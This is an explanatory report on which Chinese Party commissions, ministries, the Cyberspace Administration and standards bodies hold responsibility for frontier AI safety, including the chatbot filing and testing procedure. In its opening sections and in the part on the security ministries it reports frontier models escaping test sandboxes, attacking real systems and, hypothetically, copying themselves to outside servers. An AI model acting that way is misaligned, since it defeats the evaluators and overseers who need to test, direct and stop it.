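# Which Chinese agencies are responsible for frontier AI safety

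## What responsibility for frontier AI safety means in the Chinese system

Communist Party commissions, government ministries, an internet regulator, technical institutes and expert committees all deal with the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) in China, and no single statute defines their respective responsibilities. According to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin, the country still had no unified national AI law in early November 2026. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning ministry) had just told journalists that the government would speed up work on one. Until that law exists, anyone who wants to know which agency is responsible for the most severe AI risks has to work it out from regulations, standards, speeches and organisation charts.

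Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models and agents at a given time. Agents are systems that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only answering questions. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass harm. For example, an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon, run a large cyberattack on its own, or escape human control. Specialists call the last case loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system.

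Chinese officials know these ideas well. The loss-of-control scenario entered Chinese policy in September 2024, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A framework published that month under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC, the internet regulator) includes a passage on future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself and seeks power. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". Chinese models pose this danger too. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped a closed test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

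### One word for safety and security

All these texts use the Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". The Chinese terms for food safety, cybersecurity and national security all end in it. English speakers can distinguish AI safety (the system does harm through accident or its own behaviour) from AI security (somebody attacks or abuses the system), but a Chinese official can write about AI *anquan* without specifying which is meant. Readers can therefore learn very little from a document's title about whether it concerns catastrophe, hacking or censorship.

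The term *anquan* covers a wide range of problems, only some of which are catastrophic risks. At a press conference on 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, listed five *anquan* challenges, reported in Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The first was the opacity and bias of deep learning. The second was sudden jumps in model capability. Wang warned of "extreme" loss of control and cited frontier models that had broken out of sandboxes during safety evaluations and attacked real systems. The third was agents with too many permissions. The fourth was misuse, which included illegal content, easier entry into risky biological research and falling demand for labour. The fifth was the "technology hegemony" of certain countries, including their export controls.

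China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, covered an equally wide range of topics that month, including political rumours, foreign espionage, malicious software, supply chains and the use of algorithms in war. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary on Xi's July speech by the state news agency Xinhua, uses *anquan* both in the demand that AI stay safe, reliable and controllable and in a complaint that some countries stretch the concept of national security.

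In Chinese technical standards, "safety" usually refers to risks other than catastrophe. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated a draft national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. In a note to the translation, the translators judged that the draft mainly aims to stop AI systems from producing content the Party finds objectionable. An earlier standard on the same subject lists more than 30 risks. CSET found that it covers algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, and also includes guidelines on answering questions about China's political system. The July news article *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led "AI safety" benchmark that addresses data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as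 fact).

Observers disagree about how to interpret this. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville argued that the standards do not support the convergence with China that Western researchers imagine. Developers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and violations of "core socialist values" head the list of 31 risks that their safeguards have to cover. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, thinks the meaning of *anquan* is widening. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), a map of the bureaucracy, he writes that over about two years the CAC and the bodies under it have moved beyond political content to cyberattacks, agents and extreme risks. The two rely mostly on different documents. Colville read the tests that a model has to pass, while Sheehan gives more weight to the catalogues of risk from which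 officials will write later tests. Both can be right, though a catalogue entry does not yet oblige anyone to check a model for anything. It is more useful to check whether an *anquan* document names a route to mass harm and a party who has to act on it than to go by its title.

### The types of body

China has parallel Party and state hierarchies. The Party has its Central Committee, led by the Politburo, and the state has the State Council, the cabinet under the premier. Sheehan notes that real political power lies with the Party, which exercises it through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside state organisations.

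A Party commission sets direction for all the ministries that work in one field, such as cyberspace or science. It can tell a ministry to take a danger seriously, and the ministry has to comply, but the commission seldom handles the detail. When the Politburo reviewed new regulations for these commissions in June 2025, it wanted them to plan, discuss and oversee major tasks without taking over the functions of others, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs CPC leadership meeting to review work regulations* (2025). There are exceptions, such as the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which has the final say in certain cybersecurity reviews, according to *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) from Stanford University's DigiChina project.

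Ministries issue binding rules, grant licences and punish companies, but they generally cannot give orders to one another. The State Council has its own bodies to coordinate them. According to NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows China's legislature, such a body generally may not act in its own name, so its members carry out the decisions separately.

Some offices carry both a Party name and a state name. NPC Observer's *State Council Organizational Chart* (2023) shows the CAC and the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission as the same body. Officials call this arrangement "one institution, two nameplates". The single organisation belongs to the Party but can use its state name when it issues a regulation or fines a company. The University of Jena's *One Team, Two Nameplates* summarises a study by Zhang and Carothers, who see three purposes in the arrangement. It gives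 the Party more control, cuts bureaucratic waste, and lets institutions present themselves differently to foreigners. The Ministry of Science and Technology has a related double role because, since 2023, the whole ministry has also served as the office of a Party science commission.

The legal categories of these offices are a poor guide to what they can do. NPC Observer notes that the CAC is in practice a regulator that writes and enforces rules, although it belongs to a category of offices that, under the regulations, only assist the premier and have no independent functions.

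Public institutes work under a ministry or regulator and employ many of the people who understand the technology. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), for example, belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). These institutes can test and certify models and help draft standards, but the ministry decides what happens after a bad result.

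A standards committee brings companies, scholars and officials together to write technical documents. The most important one for AI is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which works under CAC guidance. It has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. Its standards carry force when a regulator uses them to decide whether to approve a product, as the CAC does with chatbots. The committee's other documents are advisory. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described TC260's catalogue of AI risks, the AI Safety Governance Framework, as a possible technical reference and a foundation for later policy thinking.

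The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), set up in February 2025, has the least formal power of all. It links existing institutions and is formally outside the government. It can convene people, publish and talk to foreigners. Its influence depends on its members. In a study of the association's origins, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed to Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Members like these may get a hearing that a mid-level regulator would not.

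### Seven kinds of responsibility

"Who is responsible for AI safety?" bundles together several jobs, which in older and better understood industries usually belong to different people.

| Responsibility | What its holder does | A familiar case |
|---|---|---|
| Political direction | Decides how much risk the country accepts, and for what benefit | A cabinet decides whether the country will have nuclear power at all. |
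| Approval of models | Lets a model reach the public, or refuses | An aviation authority certifies a new airliner before it carries passengers. |
| Definition of risks | Writes down which dangers count | Engineers list the failures, from icing to engine fire, that an airliner must survive. |
| Testing | Finds out whether a particular model is dangerous | Test pilots stall the aircraft on purpose to see whether it recovers. |
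| Incident response | Receives the alarm and acts on it | Operators shut down an overheating reactor while an emergency centre decides whom to evacuate. |
| Coordination | Gets separate agencies to follow one plan | An airspace office makes the air force and the airlines share the same sky. |
| Representation abroad | States the country's position and makes commitments | A delegate speaks for the country at the International Atomic Energy Agency. |

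These jobs can reasonably be split among different bodies. Many countries keep air accident investigators separate from the authority that certifies aircraft, so that nobody has to investigate their own approval. Problems arise when nobody is responsible for one of the jobs, or when the bodies responsible do not share what they know. If testers find that a model can design a pathogen but have no way to tell the people who approve models, the finding will not affect the approval decision.

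An agency may do any of these jobs for AI in general without addressing catastrophic risk. For example, it may approve every public chatbot in the country but check them only for political content.

### What an owner would need

A body would be responsible for managing catastrophic AI risk if it had a mandate to do so, the expertise to assess the risk, the power to stop a model, and the rank to direct other agencies. It would need all four, because none is effective without the others.

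Officials without a mandate have no duty to act when they see a danger, and nobody can blame them afterwards if they don't. A warning does not create that duty. In his September article, Chen Yixin called for an AI security supervision platform and closer coordination among departments, but in China Daily's account he did not say who should run the platform.

Expertise matters because dangerous capabilities are hard to detect. Testing whether a model gives real help with a pathogen requires biologists, a good deal of computing power and probably access to secret information. A regulator whose staff have spent years checking what chatbots say about politics could get acceptable answers to 2,000 questions without learning anything about the model's ability to hack into a power grid.

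An agency that finds a model dangerous needs the power to stop it in order to protect people. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and ordering a developer to close its own service does not recall the copies. For these models, the agency would need to be able to intervene before release, and perhaps before the developer finishes training.

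Rank is the condition that people outside government tend to forget. It matters because several agencies would be involved, and some have good reasons to want the model on the market. An AI-aided epidemic would involve the health authorities, and an autonomous cyberattack would involve the police, the intelligence service and the telecoms ministry. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which the leadership tightens control over technology when it feels strong and loosens it when it fears falling behind. A safety body with the same rank as the ministries that promote growth would probably lose the argument in a loosening phase, when developers are also hurrying.

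Few regulators anywhere own their field by this standard. A nuclear safety authority normally has the mandate, the experts and the power to close a plant, but it does not outrank the rest of the government. It does not need to, because reactors are few and stay in one place. A general-purpose model falls within every ministry's remit at once, which is the argument for requiring more of an agency that owns AI safety than of a nuclear regulator. A reader who finds the fourth condition too demanding can drop it and see whether the answer changes.

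### What outsiders can see

Laws and plans are the most solid evidence of who is responsible, but they have gaps. CSET compared five Chinese AI governance documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that the two oldest, both government plans, set large goals without naming who should reach them. The 2023 rules on generative AI do list departments, from internet information to public security. A model AI law drafted by scholars in 2024 gives many duties simply to "the State". Agencies could still be in charge when the documents didn't name them. Singer and Sheehan show that the science ministry led the work on the 2017 plan, that the CAC became the dominant agency from 2020, and that the NDRC gained a leading role after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Because these roles change, any chart of the system is reliable only for the year it describes.

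The order of signatures on a joint regulation is a subtler clue, because the agency that led the work is usually listed first. The NDRC has been listed second on key AI regulations since mid-2023. Sheehan links this to a coordinating role that he says the leadership gave the NDRC but never announced.

Personnel notices are less informative than they seem. On 6 November 2026 the standing committee of China's legislature removed Li Lecheng as minister of industry and information technology. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports the vote but gives no reason for it, so an outsider cannot tell whether AI policy was a factor.

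Specialists also compare readouts, the short official summaries of leaders' meetings, phrase by phrase. The newsletter AI Safety in China described the words "technology monitoring, early risk warning, and emergency response systems" in one readout as unusually specific for a text at that level. Xi used nearly the same list in his July 2026 speech, which suggests a settled policy line, but in Xinhua's quotations he did not say who should build the systems. Analysts can also read too much into short texts. Jamestown's *Divergent Implications for Xi’s Power From New Party Regulations* discusses possible interpretations of the brief notice about the Party commission rules, including that rivals were taking power away from Xi.

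Every agency has *sanding* (三定) provisions, which fix its functions, internal structure and staff numbers. These would settle most questions about responsibility, but the Party often keeps them secret. When DigiChina studied the CAC in August 2022, the agency had published neither its provisions nor its budget, and the researchers found no report of any meeting of the cyberspace commission above it. The China Media Project puts the CAC directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department, while NPC Observer's chart shows it as the office of the cyberspace commission. The chart is the better guide to formal structure, but the CAC grew out of the propaganda system, and in 2022 its director was also a deputy head of the propaganda department.

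Interviews fill some of these gaps, but with less certainty. Sheehan has heard, but could not confirm, that a vice-chair of the NDRC leads a cross-government working group on AI. He calls parts of his map informed speculation. Some dashed lines on his chart mark formal control that isn't exercised in practice, and others mark actual control that isn't formally established.

The absence of a published mandate is weak evidence that no mandate exists. A Party body could have told some office years ago to watch for catastrophic risk, and nobody outside would know. There is much better public evidence about who approves models and who can stop them, because companies have to know where to file and whose orders to obey. When the CAC halted new registrations at the ride-hailing company DiDi in 2021, investors knew at once which agency had acted, even though the CAC later withheld its full decision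 on national security grounds.

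## Party commissions and the state security bodies

Political direction comes from Xi Jinping and the six other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, who decide how much risk China accepts and pass their decisions to the ministries through Party commissions. Three commissions can claim some authority over advanced AI, although the Party created each of them to cover a broader field.

| Commission | Chair | Office | Bodies it steers |
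|---|---|---|---|
| Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Xi Jinping | The CAC, under Zhuang Rongwen | The CAC, and other ministries when they deal with the internet or data |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier | The Ministry of Science and Technology | The same ministry, provincial Party science committees and state research programmes |
| Central National Security Commission | Xi Jinping | Its own office, about which the Party publishes very little | The ministries of state security and public security, and other bodies with security duties |

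Xi took both of his chairmanships in early 2014, when the cyberspace commission was still a "leading group". The Party created the science commission only in 2023. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, identifies Ding as its head, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis from mid-2026, describes him as still working through it. In October 2026 Xinhua described Ding as a Standing Committee member and vice premier but did not mention the commission. Zhuang's position is the best documented. When the CAC republished his article from the Party journal *Qiushi* on 1 December 2026, it listed him as head of the CAC, head of the commission's office and a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

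Cai Qi may matter as much as the chairs of the three commissions, though he chairs none of them. He ranks fifth in the Standing Committee, runs the Party's General Office and has posts in both commissions that Xi chairs. Asia Society therefore expects AI warnings from the CAC and the security agencies to reach the top leadership quickly. That would make the commissions a good channel for warnings, but it doesn't show whether anyone who receives one has a duty to act on it.

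### What the commissions have done about AI risk

The cyberspace commission has the strongest case for being responsible for frontier AI safety, since its office already regulates AI services. Zhuang wrote in his *Qiushi* article that internet governance used to deal mainly with information and now extends to data, algorithms, large models and agents. He acknowledged that some of the worst problems involve several departments, and he wanted those departments to share information and to assess problems and enforce the rules together.

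But Zhuang's subject was the health of online life and public opinion. He quoted Xi's warning that the Party cannot stay in power for long if it fails to master the internet, and described problems including rumours, fraud and AI content that readers cannot tell from the truth. Wang Lihong, who had warned of extreme loss of control three months earlier, works in the same office, so the office knows about that danger. It is harder to tell whether the commission itself has ever discussed it, because its meetings leave almost no public record.

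Ding Xuexiang has spoken about AI risk more vividly than any other leader below Xi. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he called unchecked international competition in AI a "gray rhino", the Chinese official term for a large, likely and neglected danger. He compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence. Concordia AI pointed out that top officials seldom use the term, and that concrete government action has accompanied its use in finance.

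However, Ding was speaking to foreigners as a vice premier. In October 2026 he told another largely foreign audience, the advisory board of Tsinghua University's business school, that the world should develop, use and govern AI well, according to Xinhua. These remarks don't commit the science commission to anything. Asia Society describes the commission's work as coordinating large state programmes in AI, semiconductors and data infrastructure, and choosing local policy experiments to expand nationally. Such a body could fund a great deal of safety research, but it has little reason to hold back a successful Chinese model.

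The National Security Commission is the body most likely to have a mandate for catastrophic risk, but it is also where outsiders would have the most trouble seeing one. In the readout of a May 2023 meeting, the commission called for better security governance of network data and AI, so AI was on its agenda within months of ChatGPT's release. That wording does not specify which AI dangers the members had in mind, though the mention of network data suggests they were at least partly worried about leaks and foreign access.

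Researchers close to the security system have gone further than the commission has in public. Concordia AI summarised a December 2024 essay by an office head at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with close ties to the security authorities. The office head accepted that scientific innovation can cause catastrophes, and recommended steps to keep AI out of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons work. The essay did not explicitly address loss of control. It also described China developing more slowly than other countries as a national security risk, which gives readers inside the system a reason to hurry as well as to be careful.

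### What the leadership has ordered

Xi told the Politburo in October 2018 to study and prevent the potential risks of AI, and the *People's Daily* was still quoting that instruction in June 2026. Since 2024 the leadership has become more specific about what it wants built, but it has not publicly specified who should build it.

The firmest order dates from July 2024, when the Central Committee resolved at its Third Plenum to establish an oversight system for AI *anquan*. The plenum set the Party's reform programme for the following five years. The order appears in the resolution's section on national security, together with a line on cybersecurity. Unlike a statement of principle, it requires a new system, so officials can later check whether one exists. The resolution does not name a department to set the system up. The leadership may have named one elsewhere, since after the Third Plenum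 of 2013 it drew up an internal plan that gave each reform a lead department.

On 28 February 2025 the Politburo held a study session on building a safer China. According to Concordia AI, the session placed AI under "public security", alongside natural disasters, industrial accidents, food and drugs, and cybersecurity, and Xi wanted the state to prevent harm instead of reacting to it. A new national emergency plan, released three days earlier, had also listed AI among the risks to monitor. The classification matters because most of the other areas on the list have an agency responsible for them, and AI does not. For example, the Ministry of Emergency Management deals with disasters and industrial accidents, and the drug administration can pull a medicine from the shelves.

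Two months later, on 25 April 2025, the Politburo devoted a whole study session to AI. The readout of this session contained the unusually specific language on technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response, but that language was a small part of it. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) leads with mobilising resources nationwide, self-reliance and practical applications. Xi also asked for better regulatory systems and mechanisms to keep the initiative in both developing and governing AI. Overall, the text put speed first and called for preparation for accidents without specifying who should be responsible for it.

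The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) repeats the pattern at greater length. The South China Morning Post saw the draft sent to the legislature in March 2026, and The Star carried its report as *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility*. The draft mentions AI 52 times, up from 11 in the previous plan. It commits to a "full life-cycle risk management system for AI", with safety monitoring and emergency response, and promises to further define the rights and responsibilities of developers, operators and users.

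Those are the responsibilities of companies and customers, and the article mentions no equivalent promise to define agencies' responsibilities. The plan also gives top priority to the AI Plus initiative, which has a measurable target of integrating AI into 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. Nobody has set a comparable target for the risk system, such as a share of frontier models that testers must examine before release. The bureaucracy promotes people partly for meeting targets, so this difference probably affects which part of the plan gets done.

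Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 is the highest-level statement on loss of control so far. He said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly measures to prevent loss of control must improve, according to *2026世界人工智能大会观察* (王, 姚 and colleagues, 2026). China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026) sorts the speech into four points: openness, awareness of risk (which includes the demand for human control), inclusiveness and solidarity.

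The speech and its specific commitments were largely diplomatic. Xinhua reported that China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. None of these commitments gives a Chinese agency a domestic safety task.

Officials still treat such a speech as guidance. On 1 December 2026 the *People's Daily* opened a long article on "safe and controllable" AI with Xi's July remarks about risk. Ministries learn from such repetition that the line is current and that they can cite it when they ask for money or powers, but they remain free to decide how much to do.

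Documents at this level seldom name departments on any subject, so the absence of a named department for AI risk proves little by itself. The comparison with AI promotion is more informative. When the State Council turned the leadership's wishes for AI Plus into a policy document in August 2025, it told the NDRC to coordinate the work. No published document gives any agency that role for catastrophic risk.

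### The state security minister's article

Chen Yixin's article appeared on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine. Chen runs the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence service and secret police. The MSS is a government ministry, but it reports to the Party's top political-legal body, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). That body is a fourth commission, which also oversees the police and the courts.

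Chen began with Xi. In the English version by Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he arranged Xi's guidance under eight headings, of which the first was AI's importance as a strategic industry. He then set out six risks, which the finance portal JRJ (2026) reproduced in Chinese:

- Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply. Chen put the number of AI users in China at over 500 million and daily use at more than 140 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process.
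- AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws and the writing of malicious code. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as marking this change.
- Foreign intelligence services collect secrets with AI tools, and Chinese users leak them by typing sensitive material into foreign products. Open-source agents that outsiders can take over remotely add to the problem.
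- Some countries hold back technology through export controls, entity lists and closed models.
- Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions unsettle social order and make it hard to say who is responsible for a mistake.
- AI is changing warfare, as Chen thought the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran had shown.

Only the second and sixth of these come near catastrophic risk. Chen wrote of serious danger to critical information infrastructure, such as the networks behind power and banking, from attackers who can find flaws in bulk and chain them together automatically. Such an attack could cause mass harm. The list does not include biological weapons or loss of control. The item closest to loss of control is the difficulty of assigning blame when a system decides by itself, which is a legal problem and less serious than a system that nobody can stop.

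Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for the omission. Jiemian had published Wang Lihong's warning two weeks before Chen's article. The day after the article came out, the CAC released a new version of its AI governance framework, which, Martin reported, treats loss of control as a core risk. The two agencies may have described different dangers because they divide the subject, with the security agency covering threats from enemies and the regulator covering risks from the technology. That division would be sensible, but it would also mean that the agency with stronger investigative powers names fewer risks.

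Chen wanted China to speed up work on a system for preventing and controlling AI security risks. According to China Daily, his proposals included the supervision platform, closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews, research on where AI is heading, and faster work on specific laws for AI research, use and oversight. Two years after the Third Plenum ordered an oversight system, the serving minister also conceded, under his fifth risk, that existing laws, ethical principles and governance mechanisms often lag behind the technology, making effective supervision difficult to establish.

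In China Daily's account, he did not claim the system for his own ministry. Since he was writing in the CAC's magazine, he may have been accepting the CAC's lead, or reminding it that the security services expect a role in whatever it builds. Either reading fits the call for closer coordination, which agencies usually make when they want influence without full responsibility.

### What the spies and the police can do

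The MSS can gather intelligence on foreign models and on the groups that misuse them, hunt for spies inside Chinese laboratories, and warn companies about attacks. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), which runs the police, has more routine powers over ordinary businesses. Asia Society singles out its 11th Bureau, which regulates company networks through a "graded protection" system. Operators rank each network by the damage a breach would cause, and higher-ranked networks face stricter controls and more inspection. The police can also investigate and arrest hackers within China.

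If a criminal group used an AI agent to find a flaw in the software of a regional power grid, the police could make the grid company repair its systems and could look for the group, while the MSS could try to establish whether a foreign government was behind it. For AI-enabled cyberattacks, such responses may matter more than anything a standards committee writes, but they begin only once somebody has a target. Neither ministry has a published procedure for testing, before release, whether a new Chinese model could discover such flaws by itself.

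Both ministries are also built to deal with people who mean harm. If a model copies itself to outside servers during a test, there is no accomplice to arrest or foreign handler to expose. There may well be a culprit behind an AI-aided pathogen, but by the time the police identify one, the health authorities are handling the outbreak. The ministries' view therefore covers only part of catastrophic risk, even when individual officers are well informed.

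The MSS also has a conflict of interest in deciding whether a dangerous AI capability should exist, because intelligence services want good hacking tools. Martin observed that Chen did not discuss AI in China's own offensive operations. Recorded Future News, Martin's outlet, had earlier reported on leaked documents that appeared to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Beijing routinely denies conducting such operations. America's National Security Agency, which both attacks and defends networks, has the same conflict of interest.

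However, the MSS has more relevant expertise around it than Chen's list suggests. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center examines software and equipment for security flaws, and Western security researchers have long linked it to the ministry. According to Concordia AI, the centre's researcher was among the specialists who published commentaries on the first AI Safety Governance Framework, and highlighted its passages on loss of human control, value alignment (making a system's aims match people's) and emergency response. One article doesn't show that the centre has a testing programme, but if the ministry ever took on the evaluation of frontier models, it would probably start there, and it might not announce it.

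### The claim that the Party owns it

People who know the Chinese system sometimes argue that the Party is responsible for catastrophic AI risk, as it is for everything else, because it decides when ministries disagree. The argument has merit because a Party commission outranks every ministry, can reach companies through the agencies below it, and needs no statute to act. If Xi decided that a model was too dangerous to release, the developer would not release it.

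That is a reason to think the Party could own the risk. But owning it, in the sense used here, also requires a mandate and the expertise to know which models to worry about, and there is little public evidence of either. No commission has published a mandate for catastrophic AI risk, announced staff to work on it, or set out a procedure for bringing worrying test results to its members. Secrecy explains some of this, but perhaps less than it seems to, because the cyberspace commission's final say in certain cybersecurity reviews is public, and AI developers would have just as much need to know about a similar procedure for models.

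The commissions also depend on their offices and on the ministries for technical judgement. Asia Society concluded in mid-2026 that no single Chinese body both specialises in evaluating the risks of frontier models and has authority over the fields those models affect. It found the same gap between expertise and authority in Washington, so the problem is not unique to Party rule.

Asia Society calls the system "fragmented by design" and argues that since the 2022 Party Congress, Xi has balanced responsibility for AI among several senior leaders instead of giving it to one. Cai Qi oversees information control and security, and Ding Xuexiang oversees science and planning. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing is responsible for industry, and Vice Premier He Lifeng for finance and the trade talks with the United States. The armed forces follow commercial AI through a separate channel. Only Xi oversees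 all of these areas. If a model raised biological, military and commercial questions together, they would have to go to Xi, who has many other matters to decide, before anyone could weigh them against one another.

Without a permanent body in charge of AI safety, the Party could still create one quickly after an AI disaster, as it did for COVID-19. In January 2020, once the leadership accepted that the outbreak was serious, it set up a central group to run the response, and ministries and provinces then followed its direction. But officials in Wuhan had known of the disease for weeks before the group existed. A body created after an AI disaster could limit the damage, but it would be too late to test the model beforehand or stop its developer from publishing the weights.

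The Party may already have the beginnings of a more permanent body. Asia Society mentions a reported leading group on the semiconductor industry, whose office sits in the NDRC and includes a separate organisation for AI under Huang Ru, a chip scientist and vice-chair of the NDRC. According to Asia Society, it works on supply chains, hardware, computing infrastructure and coordination between agencies. Of these, only the coordination would help much against a dangerous model.

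## The Cyberspace Administration and its power to approve models

Any company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public needs the CAC's approval first. This is the only published procedure in China that lets officials examine a general-purpose AI model before its public release. It is easier to study than the work of the Party commissions because hundreds of companies have been through it and some of their lawyers have talked to researchers.

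The CAC's power comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which it issued jointly with six other agencies in July 2023. According to the law firm Han Kun (2023), these were the NDRC, MIIT, the ministries of education, science and public security, and the broadcasting regulator. *A Practitioner's Guide To China's New Generative AI Reg* (Luo and Dan, 2023) describes the measures as China's first regulation specific to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. An early draft would have used an older type of security assessment in which the police also took part, but the final text dropped that assessment. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (2024), the pseudonymous researcher Bit Wise concluded that the CAC alone enforces the filing rules.

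Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing (备案) from generative AI services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice includes ordinary chatbots and image generators. For the filing, it refers to a 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, which lets a company file up to ten working days after its service goes live. Read literally, the filing requirement describes a registry, but in practice the CAC tests generative AI services before letting them go live.

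### How a chatbot gets approved

Suppose a company in Guangzhou has built a general chatbot. A guide from the Guangzhou city government, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out what happens next:

1. The company reports to the provincial cyberspace office, the CAC's local counterpart, and collects a filing form.
2. It assesses its own model and assembles the file. This includes a security assessment report, an account of the algorithm and training data, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for its data labellers, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
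3. It hands over the file with two kinds of test account. One reaches the chatbot with its extra moderation filters switched on, and the other reaches it without them.
4. The provincial office reads the papers and tests the model. If the office is dissatisfied, it tells the company what to change, and the company submits again.
5. The provincial office sends the application to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews both the papers and the technology a second time. If the CAC approves, the company gets a filing number to display in its product. If not, the company has to start the filing again.

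The process usually takes two to five months, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. It can cost tens of thousands of yuan, which ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes as trivial for a large laboratory but painful for a student start-up. A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model goes through a lighter procedure called registration (登记), which the local cyberspace office handles. The Guangzhou guide does not require these companies to submit a security assessment report.

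For its own assessment, the company follows the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so it does not bind anyone by itself, but its introduction names filing as one of its uses. In CSET's translation, the three main tests of a model's answers look like this:

| What the company tests | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
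|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of 31 listed risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90 per cent of answers clean |
| Whether the model refuses what it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95 per cent refused |
| Whether it answers sensitive but permitted questions | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5 per cent refused |

The last test prevents companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss China at all. Its questions cover China's political system, culture, history and heroes, along with gender, age and health. The company must update all three question banks at least once a month. It also needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and must reject any source of training data in which more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".

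Meeting these numbers may not be enough. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, reports advice from NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services. NetEase tells developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent, because provincial offices often demand more than the standard does. The official tests also matter because a company can misreport the results of its own tests. An anonymous technology worker in Beijing has argued that developers can train on forbidden data and conceal it.

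Outsiders do not know exactly what the officials ask. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC has hired outside agencies to do the testing, but did not name the agencies. All the insiders Bit Wise spoke to expected the tests to focus on content.

### Whether filing is a licence

Scholars disagree about whether this procedure amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, writes that many companies merely register their assessments with local offices and need no licence. Sheehan considers it closer to licensing, because regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied. The Guangzhou guide supports Sheehan's view, since a company gets its number only after two rounds of review.

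A refusal is seldom final. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it isn't really possible to fail, because a company that does not pass adjusts its model and tries again, though some repeat this for a long time. The CAC publishes only the models it approves, so outsiders can't tell how many it has held back, or whether it has ever held one back over a dangerous capability.

Companies that skip the procedure risk losing access to customers. According to Han Kun's lawyers, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services at the end of July 2023 because they lacked the required licences. Under the Interim Measures, regulators can also order a provider to suspend its service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it.

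The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had approved 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, and local offices had registered another 955 apps and functions built on approved models, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Ten months earlier, it had approved 748 services, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Approvals sped up during 2026. The CAC announced 48 new services in March and 124 in September, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2025), and it added 133 more in November. At that rate, officials are approving more than two services a day, so they probably have little time to spend on any one model.

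### What the tests look for

The standard sorts its 31 risks into five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets, unfair competition |
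| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harming someone's health, defamation, misuse of personal information |
| Unfitness for sensitive uses | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or automatic control |

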